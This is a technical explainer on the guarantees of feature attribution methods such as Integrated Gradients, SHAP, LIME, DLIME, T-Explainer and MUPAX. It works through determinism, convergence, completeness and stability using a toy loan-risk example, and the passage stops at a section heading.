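# What feature attribution methods can and cannot guarantee: determinism, convergence, axioms and stability

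## Attribution scores and the promises made for them

A feature attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The features are usually pixels for an image classifier, words for a text classifier, and fields such as income, debt and missed payments for a model that scores loan applications. People apply these methods mostly to neural networks and large tree ensembles, which nobody can understand just by reading their parameters.

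Lending is a useful example because the law already requires something close to an attribution. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific and principal reasons (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, 2024). The reasons must also, in the CFPB's words, "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (2022) made clear that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but the duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation. A new circular of May 2026 restated it for machine-learning models,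 according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

If the model is a short weighted sum, the lender can work out the reasons for a decision from the weights. This doesn't work with a neural network, and attribution looks like the obvious substitute. The lender would score the columns, sort them by score, and report the top few.

Nobody has a true list of the model's reasons to check attribution scores against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) considered the obvious empirical tests. One is to alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measure how far the model's output drops. But the output may drop only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They found no empirical test that could tell apart artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and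 faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. This is largely why the case for a method so often rests on formal promises.

### Model, input, baseline and value function

The model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features into a single number, such as a predicted risk of default. An attribution for f at x is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one score per feature.

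A feature's contribution to a prediction can only be stated relative to a point of comparison. The baseline x′ is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which the method explains the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by the way people assign blame to a cause, which is to imagine the cause absent. For an object-recognition network, they use a black image to represent absence. A lender might compare the applicant with a fictional person who has no debts, or with the whole pool of past applicants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as any function that takes a model, a baseline distribution and an input and returns scores. Under this definition, a single reference input is a distribution with all its weight on that input.

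Some methods also need a value function: a rule v(S) that says what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known. Most models cannot run with empty columns, so somebody has to decide what goes into them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common rules:

- Single-reference: keep the features in S and set the others to their values in x′.
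- Interventional (or marginal): keep the features in S, fill in the others from a baseline distribution, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: average the output over the data, given that the features in S have the values they have in x.

The interventional and conditional rules agree when the features are independent and generally differ when the features are correlated.

### Four methods on one small function

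A toy risk score is given by f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂², where x₁ is the applicant's debt and x₂ is the number of missed payments, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The applicant is at (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The score is 1 for the applicant and 0 at the baseline, so the rise to be explained is 1.

The simplest of the four methods is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified gradient attribution by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. For their pictures, they kept only the magnitudes. In the toy example, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂² = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 2·x₁·x₂ = 2, so the attribution is (1, 2). The method uses no baseline.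 The attributions are rates, so a tiny increase in missed payments raises the risk score about twice as much as an equal increase in debt. They add up to 3, which is unrelated to the rise of 1.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here the line consists of the points (α, α). Along it, the partial derivative with respect to the first input is α², which integrates to 1/3, and the partial derivative with respect to the second is 2α², which integrates to 2/3. The attribution is therefore (1/3, 2/3), which sums to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path, the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with a finite sum.

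The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. With features as the players and N as the set of all of them,

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S ⊆ N that leaves out feature i. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i: how much the value function changes when i joins the features already known. The weight in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is an average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. It is also the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, and much of its reputation rests on this.

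With the single-reference value function, the toy example gives v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 0, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 1. In either order, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives the attribution (1/2, 1/2). With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate, so software usually samples them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these values into wide use under the name SHAP. They defined SHAP values with the conditional value function but computed them by assuming independent features, which amounts to using the interventional one. The two can give quite different answers. Suppose a model uses only debt, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the second column equals the first for every applicant, with half of them at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). For an applicant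 at (1, 1), the interventional rule gives the Shapley values (1/2, 0). The conditional rule gives (1/4, 1/4), because the second column reveals the value of the first. Both are called SHAP values, but a lender who must report the factors "actually scored" would presumably want the first answer, while someone studying what the columns reveal about risk might want the second. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, usually differs from the sampling versions mainly because it uses a conditional value function and they typically use an interventional one.

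LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, goes about it differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to f in the neighbourhood of x and take its coefficients as the explanation. The neighbours come from masks z, vectors of zeros and ones that say which parts of the input to keep. Write h(z) for the input that results from mask z. For an image, a 0 might grey out a patch; in the toy example it sets a feature to its baseline value. LIME draws masks at random, runs the model on each h(z), and chooses the weights w that minimise

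Σ π(z) · (f(h(z)) − w·z)² + Ω(w).

The kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives a neighbour z less weight the greater its distance D from x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in the explanation.

In the toy example, we allow both features and use each of the four masks once instead of drawing masks at random. The full mask has weight 1, and each mask with one feature missing has weight a. The empty mask contributes no error whatever w is, so the sum to minimise is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + a·w₁² + a·w₂², and the solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + a). With a = 1/2, the attribution is (2/5, 2/5). The user sets a through the kernel width, and there is no mathematical rule for choosing the right value.

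Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular kernel and no penalty, this regression gives the Shapley values. Their kernel puts infinite weight on the empty and full masks, so the fit must be exact there. In the toy example, this requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and minimising w₁² + w₂² under that constraint again gives (1/2, 1/2).

| Method | Score for x₁ (debt) | Score for x₂ (missed payments) | Sum |
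|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value, single-reference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, all four masks, a = 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |

### Two exact answers that disagree

The second and third rows both account for the rise of 1 exactly, with no sampling or rounding. But missed payments are the principal reason for the high risk score in the second row, while the two reasons tie in the third.

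The results differ because the methods use different values of f. The single-reference Shapley value depends on f only at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₁·x₂² and x₁·x₂ are equal, so both functions have the same Shapley values. Integrated Gradients depends on f along the diagonal, where the two functions differ. For x₁·x₂, Sarpong and Commey get (1/2, 1/2) from both methods.

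Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Although Integrated Gradients was their own method, they wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

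The baseline matters as much as the method. Suppose we move it from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so that the comparison is with somebody who has the same debt but no missed payments. Both methods then return (0, 1) for x₁·x₂², which differs from what either gave before. I would not call any of these scores an error, because changing the baseline changes the comparison, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison produced them.

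An analyst who tries out attribution methods on a linear model will see little difference between them. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, Integrated Gradients gives feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Lundberg and Lee derive the same expression for SHAP when the features are independent, with the average of feature i in place of the baseline value x′ᵢ.

### Five questions inside the word "reliable"

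When somebody calls an attribution method reliable, they may mean any of five things.

1. Does the procedure repeat itself, so that a second run on the same model and input returns the same scores, which LIME's random draws put in doubt, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses?
2. Does its output approach a fixed limit as the number of samples or steps grows?
3. Does that limit satisfy axioms, such as the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction?
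4. Do the scores survive small changes, whether to the input or to the way the model was trained?
5. Do the scores tell the user anything true about the model, for instance that lowering the applicant's debt would lower the predicted risk?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. A program that returns (0, 0) for every model and every input is deterministic and perfectly stable, but useless. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, computed exactly on the toy function, satisfy the first three but still leave the lender without an agreed principal reason. The fifth question is the one the applicant cares about, and the promises are weakest there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a broad family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature increases the output.

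### Three words with several meanings

The literature makes these questions harder to keep apart than they need to be, because it uses the same few words for different properties.

"Consistency" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two unrelated meanings. Lundberg and Lee use it to mean that if a feature's marginal contributions do not fall from one model to another, its score does not fall either. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) uses the word in the same way. Mayer and Wüthrich use it as statisticians do, for an estimate that converges to the exact Shapley value as the sample grows. From here on, "monotonicity" refers to the first meaning and "estimator consistency" to the second.

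Here, "completeness" means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Game theorists call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Elsewhere, "complete" can describe a ranking of the features with no pair tied or undecided, which we call a total ranking.

"Stability" can refer to changes in the input or changes in the model. Input stability means that a small change in the input changes the attribution only slightly. The Lipschitz condition, which Sarpong and Commey list among the axioms, is one exact version. It requires a constant L such that the distance between the attributions at any two inputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. Retraining stability means that models trained the same way, but with different random seeds or data samples, get similar attributions. Some people also call a method "stable" when two runs on the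 same model and input agree, but we call it "deterministic" if it makes no random draws.

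## What makes an explanation procedure deterministic

An applicant who asks twice why a lender turned her down should get the same reasons twice. People who call an explanation procedure "deterministic" usually have something like this in mind, but they use the word for four different properties:

- The procedure makes no random draw, so the model, the input and the declared settings fix its output. This is the sense adopted earlier.
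- The procedure makes random draws with a fixed seed. The seed is the number from which a program computes its whole sequence of "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same draws.
- The procedure makes random draws, and its output approaches a fixed number as the draws accumulate.
- The procedure returns exactly the same bits every time it runs on real hardware.

For the toy risk score x₁·x₂², a program that goes through both orders of arrival finds the exact Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2), without random draws. A program that randomly samples orders instead, as software does when there are many features, averages draws of (0, 1), when debt comes first, and (1, 0), when missed payments come first.

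Ten draws split evenly only about a quarter of the time (252 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences). Suppose a seed produces seven orders with missed payments first. The program then returns (0.7, 0.3) on every run and reports debt as the principal reason, although the two reasons tie. The average would converge to 1/2 if the lender kept drawing orders instead of stopping at ten.

Fixing the seed hid the error of 0.2 without reducing it. Without a fixed seed, a second run would probably have given different scores and alerted the lender. A lender that would rather report debt could also choose a seed that gives that result. Debt comes out ahead under about 38% of seeds, so the lender would only have to try a few. An auditor needs the seed to reproduce a result, but to judge the result she should run the procedure with several seeds and see how much the scores vary.

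Repeatability on its own is also very cheap: the useless program that returns (0, 0) for every model and every input has it too.

### How much LIME varies from run to run

LIME's explanations vary because each run draws new neighbours. For tabular data, these are usually artificial rows drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures of this variation, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

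The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs pick the same features. Each explanation has the same number of features, and the VSI is the percentage of them that two runs share, averaged over all pairs of runs. If three runs return {debt, missed payments}, {debt, income} and {debt, missed payments}, the pairs share 50%, 100% and 50% of their features, and the VSI is 67.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature keeps roughly the same coefficient across repeated runs. It puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient in each run, finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, and averages this share over the features. Noisy runs have wide intervals, which overlap easily, so the CSI can be high just because the estimates are imprecise.

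In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani and colleagues tested both indices on 56,311 loan cases from several Italian financial institutions, about 3% of which were bad payers. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 20 features and ran LIME ten times on one customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, keeping seven features per explanation. With a kernel width of 3 and a ridge penalty (which discourages large coefficients) of 1, the VSI was 89.44 and the CSI was 92.7. With a kernel width of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.001, the CSI was 57.46 and the VSI was 14.17, meaning that two runs shared only about one feature in seven.

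The difference between the two published VSI values is more trustworthy than the exact values. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so with seven features the VSI must be a multiple of 1/315, and neither published value is. The experiment also covers only one customer and changes two settings at once, so we cannot tell which setting caused the instability.

Other experiments found less variation, at least for some models. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images and compared their rankings of the ten most important patches using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. LIME averaged 0.889, and two modified versions of it scored 0.852 and 0.723.

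A user can make LIME more stable by widening the kernel, but the explanation then fits the model less closely. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) studied this trade-off on a curve with one input variable. Widening the kernel raised the CSI, because points spread over a longer interval determine a slope more precisely, but it worsened the fit, because a straight line follows a curve less closely over a longer interval. Their method lets the user set a required quality of fit, then searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The search itself starts from random kernel widths. They tested the method on a model of mortality risk, using two people from a health survey. One needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, and the stability indices for that person were low.

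They also argue against the ridge penalty. The rows that LIME draws lie exactly on the model's surface, so there is no noise to suppress, and with a narrow kernel the penalty mostly pushes the coefficients towards zero. An explanation in which every coefficient is close to zero changes little from run to run. In the credit experiment, the steady setting had a penalty a thousand times larger than the unsteady one, so some of its steadiness may come from this shrinkage.

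None of this determines which settings are right. *Green LIME* (2025) describes choosing a reasonable kernel width as difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown. Drawing more samples does not settle such choices either. In *GLIME* (2023), changing the reference (the values that replace masked parts of the input) often changed LIME's top feature, even with more than 2,000 samples.

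### DLIME: training data instead of random draws

The most direct remedy is to stop drawing. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, replaced LIME's artificial rows with real ones from the training data:

1. Cluster the training data. Every row starts as a cluster of its own, and the program keeps merging the two closest clusters. It then cuts the resulting tree at the largest gap between successive merges, which gave two clusters for each of their data sets.
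2. Find the training row nearest to the input x, and take the cluster that it belongs to.
3. Fit a linear regression to the model's predictions on all the rows of that cluster, and report the coefficients.

Zafar and Khan compared DLIME with LIME on three medical data sets, using a random forest and a neural network on each. They explained one randomly chosen test case ten times, with 5,000 artificial rows per LIME run, and measured the average Jaccard distance between the sets of selected features. The Jaccard distance between two explanations is the fraction of all the features in either explanation that appear in only one of them. If two explanations have five features each and share three, four of the seven distinct features appear in only one explanation, so the distance is 4/7, or 57%.

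| Data set | LIME, random forest | LIME, neural network | DLIME, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.43% | 57.95% | 0 |
| Liver patients | 17.87% | 55.00% | 0 |
| Hepatitis patients | 16.46% | 39.04% | 0 |

The zeros follow from DLIME's design, because nothing in it can vary between runs. The experiment is more informative about LIME, which varied much more on the neural networks than on the forests. But the experiment used one test case per data set, so we can't tell how typical these numbers are.

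DLIME's explanations depend on the training data instead. Suppose the applicant's cluster in the toy example consists of past applicants at (1, 1), (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). The model gives them scores of 1, 1/4 and 1/2, and the plane through these three points has slopes of 1 for debt and 3/2 for missed payments. If the past applicant at (1, 1/2) is replaced with one at (1, 0), whose score is 0, both slopes become 1. Missed payments are then no longer the principal reason, even though the model and the applicant being explained are the same. The user also has to choose the number of clusters and the scale of each column. The scale matters because measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars changes which rows are close together.

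A cluster can also have too few rows to be a good neighbourhood. The hepatitis data had 80 usable rows, of which 64 went into training, so the smaller of the two clusters had at most 32 rows for fitting a linear model with up to 20 features. Visani and colleagues say more generally that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training points are scarce, and Zafar and Khan themselves name the number of samples as a limitation.

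Their description doesn't make clear how local the explanation is. If the regression simply uses every row in the cluster, everybody in that cluster gets the same coefficients, and two clusters give two explanations for the whole population. The printed pseudocode uses the distances from x as the regression's target, so taken literally, it never uses the model's predictions. Perhaps the distances should serve as weights, as they do in LIME.

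### T-Explainer: derivatives from finite differences

Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *T-Explainer*, do without neighbours altogether. They start from the first-order Taylor approximation

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·h,

and take the partial derivatives as the scores. This makes T-Explainer a version of gradient attribution. What is new is that it needs only the model's outputs, because it estimates each derivative by moving one feature a small step h up and down:

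∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h.

For missed payments in the toy example, the two-sided formula gives [(1 + h)² − (1 − h)²]/(2h) = 2, whatever h is. It gives 1 for debt, so the attribution is (1, 2), the same as the gradient. The one-sided formula would give 2 + h for missed payments. In general, for smooth models, the two-sided formula's error shrinks in proportion to h² and the one-sided formula's error in proportion to h.

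The step size h still has to be chosen. If h is too large, the formula misses the curvature of the model, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two outputs. T-Explainer runs a binary search for a step at which the Taylor formula reproduces f(x) well. The lower limit of the search is the smallest distance between any two rows of the data set, so the data can still affect the result, since adding one near-duplicate row changes that limit.

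When a model's output jumps, the step size can determine the score. For example, a decision tree might give a risk of 0.2 when missed payments are below 0.95 and 0.8 otherwise. At x = 1, a step of 0.01 gives a score of 0, and a step of 0.1 gives (0.8 − 0.2)/0.2 = 3. Both scores are repeatable. Ortigossa and colleagues acknowledge that T-Explainer does not yet fully support tree-based models and can be unstable near decision boundaries. Derivatives also make no sense for columns that hold categories, so T-Explainer spreads their zeros and ones into small intervals, refits a copy of the model on the altered data, and explains the copy.

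To measure repeatability, Ortigossa and colleagues explained each input several times and took the largest distance of any explanation from the average one. They call this Run Explanation Stability. These are the results for one of their neural network architectures:

| Method | Synthetic, 4 features | Synthetic, 20 features | Home-equity loans, 23 features | Particle collisions, 28 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
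| T-Explainer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.205 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.0000009 | 0.000007 |

Different methods' scores have different scales, so the most meaningful comparison is whether a score is zero. SHAP's score is zero on four features and clearly non-zero on the rest. Ortigossa and colleagues explain that the SHAP software computes values deterministically when there are few features and switches to random sampling when there are many, so whether SHAP is deterministic depends on the number of features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on two of its data sets.

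T-Explainer's explanations are repeatable, but LIME, which is random, scored better on some other measures. On the home-equity loans, the experimenters made tiny changes to the inputs and measured the relative change in the explanations. With the same network, LIME's explanations changed less, averaging 3.84 against 8.49 for T-Explainer. On the particle data, they kept only the top-ranked feature, set the others to zero, and measured how closely the model's output matched the original. LIME scored 0.716 and T-Explainer 0.632, where 1 is a perfect match. T-Explainer did better than LIME in many of the other comparisons, but the exceptions show that a deterministic procedure can be less faithful than a random one.

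### The numerical error of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also makes no random draws, but most programs do not compute it exactly. They take g(α), the partial derivative at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, at a finite number of points and use a weighted average of these values in place of the integral. In the toy example, g(α) is α² for debt and 2α² for missed payments, so we can see exactly how wrong the result is:

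| Points | Debt (exact: 1/3) | Missed payments (exact: 2/3) | Sum (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right endpoints: 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 | 0.385 | 0.770 | 1.155 |
| Ten midpoints: 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 0.3325 | 0.665 | 0.9975 |
| Two Gauss points: about 0.211 and 0.789 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The right endpoints overestimate both scores because both derivatives rise along the path. Midpoints mostly cancel this error. Gauss points are placed to make the average exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree, and two points are enough for any polynomial up to degree three.

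Calculus also gives an upper bound on the integral's error before the run. With n equal steps, the error is at most max|g′|/(2n) for right endpoints and max|g″|/(24n²) for midpoints. For debt with n = 10, the right-endpoint bound is 0.1 and the actual error is 0.052, while the midpoint bound and error are both 0.00083. Using ten times as many steps reduces the error about tenfold with right endpoints and a hundredfold with midpoints. A user who runs the ten-endpoint version twice gets 0.385 both times, so they cannot detect this error by repeating the run.

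Completeness lets the user check the approximation without knowing g. The exact scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so any gap between the computed sum and this difference must come from the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and increasing the number of steps if the gap is too large; in their experience, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. With d features, at least one score must be off by at least the gap divided by d. The ten right endpoints leave a gap of 0.155, so at least one score is off by at least 0.0775, and the score for missed payments is off by 0.103.

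A gap of zero does not prove that the scores are right, because errors with opposite signs can cancel. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)·x₂², again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the path, the partial derivatives are α² and 1 − α², so the exact attribution is again (1/3, 2/3). The two derivatives add up to 1 at every point, so the computed scores add up to 1 whichever points we use. Ten right endpoints give (0.385, 0.615). A single right endpoint gives (1, 0), which reverses the ranking even though the gap is zero.

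Midpoints and Gauss points also need smooth derivatives to converge quickly, and many neural networks do not have them. A ReLU network is built from units that compute max(0, z), so its output consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, where the derivative jumps. For example, both partial derivatives of f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2/3) jump from 0 to 1 a third of the way along the path, so each feature should get 2/3. Ten midpoints give 0.7, a hundred give 0.67 and a thousand give 0.667. Using ten times as many points now reduces the error only tenfold. The two Gauss points, which were exact before, give 1/2.

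For such networks, the error is still at most V/(2n) for n midpoints and V/n for n right endpoints, where V is the total amount by which g rises and falls along the path. In this example V is 1. A deep network can have many kinks between baseline and input, so V may be large and hard to know. The user can then only check completeness and double n to see whether the scores change.

### When the same formula returns different numbers

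Input × Gradient, in the last row of the repeatability table, multiplies each feature's value by its derivative. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. Neither method uses random draws, yet Ortigossa and colleagues measured differences between runs of roughly 0.000001 to 0.00002 for both and do not give a cause. Differences this small might come from rounding, although the results of Integrated Gradients, from the same software library, stayed within their threshold between runs.

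Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million again, and subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and in some programs the order in which the partial results are combined depends on which thread finishes first. The result can then vary between runs even with a fixed random seed.

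Batching is another source of variation in large models. A server that runs a language model usually groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits its sums. A user who cannot control the batch can therefore get slightly different numbers from the same prompt, depending on how many other people are using the server. This can happen even when rerunning an identical batch gives identical results and the random choice of words is turned off.

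This variation carries over to feature attributions, and some methods amplify it. Suppose each output of the model is off by up to 0.00001. A marginal contribution in the Shapley value is the difference between two outputs, so it can be off by at most 0.00002, and so can the Shapley value, which is an average of these contributions. A central difference divides the difference between two outputs by twice the step size h, so with h = 0.001 the error in the derivative can reach 0.01, a thousand times the error in the output. A very small step is therefore a bad choice for a model behind such a server, even if the model is smooth.

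Errors of this size matter most when scores are close. The exact Shapley values in the toy example tie at 1/2, and a program that sorts the rounded values may put debt first on one run and missed payments first on the next. A lender can avoid this by setting a minimum difference in advance and reporting anything smaller as a tie.

When a model generates text and two candidate words have almost the same probability, a rounding error can decide which one it picks, and everything after that word may be different. An attribution computed on a fresh run could then explain a different answer from the one the user received. It is safer to store the original answer and attribute the probability that the model assigns to it. The scores may still differ in their last digits, but they all refer to the same text.

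## What it means for an explanation to converge, and to what

People often say that a random procedure's scores converge, as the sampled Shapley values of the toy risk score do. But "converge" has several precise meanings, and some don't help a lender who has to stop after a fixed number of draws.

### Three kinds of convergence

Write φ̂ₙ for the score that a procedure gives a feature after n draws, and φ for the limit.

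- Convergence in probability: for every margin ε > 0, P(|φ̂ₙ − φ| > ε) → 0 as n grows.
- Almost sure convergence: P(φ̂ₙ → φ) = 1. With probability 1, a run that never stops gets within any given margin of φ and then stays there.
- Finite-sample error bound: for every margin ε and failure probability δ, a formula gives a number of draws n(ε, δ) beyond which P(|φ̂ₙ − φ| > ε) ≤ δ.

Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but not the other way round. Suppose the nth estimate in a sequence is off by 1 with probability 1/n, independently of the others, and is otherwise exact. The chance of an error shrinks to zero, so the estimates converge in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma errors almost surely occur infinitely often, and the estimates do not converge almost surely.

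This difference hardly matters to somebody limited to 1,000 draws, because neither property bounds the error at that point. A program could return zeros for the first million draws, start averaging only then, and still converge almost surely. Only a finite-sample bound limits the error in the scores that the lender will report. The central limit theorem is a useful compromise because it gives an approximate error bar. For an average of n independent draws with standard deviation s, the error is approximately normal with standard deviation s/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. The approximation can be poor when n is small.

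A convergence guarantee concerns only the distance between the scores and their limit, and the limit may be worthless. For example, a program could never run the model and instead repeatedly pick one of the d features uniformly at random, give it a point, and finally report each feature's share of the points. Each share would converge almost surely to 1/d, with a good finite-sample bound.

A convergence theorem establishes that a limit exists, but showing that the limit is worth computing requires a separate argument. For sampled Shapley values, that argument comes first, because the axioms determine the target quantity and sampling only estimates it. For many other methods, the limit is defined only by the procedure itself.

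### MUPAX and its theorem

Dentamaro, Franchini and colleagues (2025), in *MUPAX*, write that explanation techniques should ideally be deterministic, model-agnostic (applicable to any model) and guaranteed to converge, and they present MUPAX as a method that is all three. It works like this:

1. Divide the input into blocks, such as patches of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps some blocks and sets the others to zero. Run the model on the masked input and compute the loss μ, which measures how far the output is from the true label.
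3. Accept the masked input if μ is at most a threshold W, and discard it otherwise. Dentamaro and colleagues set W at the 20th percentile of the losses in an initial round of sampling, so about one mask in five passes.
4. Average the accepted inputs, each with weight 1/(μ + 1), so that inputs with a lower loss count for more.

Write X(α) for the value of pixel α in the original input. According to the theorem, the score of α converges almost surely to

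φ(α) = X(α) · P(mask keeps α | mask accepted) · E[1/(μ + 1) | mask keeps α, mask accepted].

The proof uses the strong law of large numbers. The inputs are non-negative and the weights are at most 1, so every term in the average lies between 0 and X(α). The accepted masks are independent draws from one distribution, so the average converges almost surely to its expected value. Splitting the expected value into factors gives the formula. Dentamaro and colleagues then use the central limit theorem to show that the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of accepted masks.

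The same proof would work if the procedure accepted only masks with a loss above W, or if it weighted each mask by the number of blocks it keeps. The theorem holds for any model, any loss and any number of dimensions because it assumes almost nothing about them. For the same reason, it is not evidence that MUPAX's steps pick out important features.

Dentamaro and colleagues also call MUPAX deterministic because its theory "uses concepts from measure theory", but measure theory is the standard language of probability and describes random procedures too. MUPAX draws its masks at random, so two runs generally return different maps, and only the limit is fixed. LIME also has a fixed limit. In practice even MUPAX's limit can vary, because it depends on W, which comes from a random initial round.

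Because the terms are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 185 accepted masks are enough to put any one pixel's score within 0.1·X(α) of its limit with 95% probability. Dentamaro and colleagues used 200 masks for their CT scans, but if that number counts every mask drawn, only about 40 were accepted.

Forty accepted masks are very few for a full-resolution scan, which has more than 16,000 blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels. To estimate the noise in the resulting map, we assume that each mask keeps each block independently with probability 1/2. The share of the 40 accepted masks that keep a given block then has a standard error of about 0.08. Selecting the best fifth of the masks can shift these shares away from 1/2, but the squared shifts, added over all blocks, cannot exceed ln(5)/2, or about 0.8. A few blocks could still stand out, but the root-mean-square shift is at most 0.007, less than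 a tenth of the noise. Sampling error is less of a concern on the smaller photographs, which have 256 patches and about 400 accepted masks, because the noise is about 0.025 and the root-mean-square shift can be as large as 0.056.

### Testing the limit on a small example

More sampling would remove the noise, so we next check what the explanation converges to. The following calculation is ours, not the MUPAX paper's. We give the toy risk score a third column that the model ignores, the number of years at the current address, and explain an applicant at (1, 1, 10). The loss is 1 − x₁·x₂², W is 0.5, and all eight masks are equally likely.

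The loss is 0 if a mask keeps both debt and missed payments, and 1 otherwise. Two masks therefore have a loss of 0, the one that keeps all three features and the one that drops only the address column. Both have weight 1.

| Feature | Value | Share of accepted masks that keep it | Limit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years at address (ignored by the model) | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |

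The irrelevant address column ranks first, with five times the score of the next column. Further sampling only makes this ranking more certain. The chance that no accepted mask kept the address column, which would put it last, is 1 in 16 after four accepted masks and 1 in 1,024 after ten.

The factor X(α) is part of the problem because it makes the score depend on units. If the lender records the ten years as one decade, the score drops from 5 to 1/2. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the feature's value (minus the baseline), but its other factor is an average derivative, which is zero for a column the model ignores. MUPAX instead uses the share of accepted masks that keep the column. For an ignored column, this equals the share among all masks, here 1/2, so MUPAX fails the dummy property even without X(α). Dropping X(α) and subtracting the share among all masks would give (1/2, 1/2,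 0), which looks much more sensible.

For photographs, the same factor means that of two pixels with equal effects on the model, the brighter one gets the higher score.

### What the masking experiments measure

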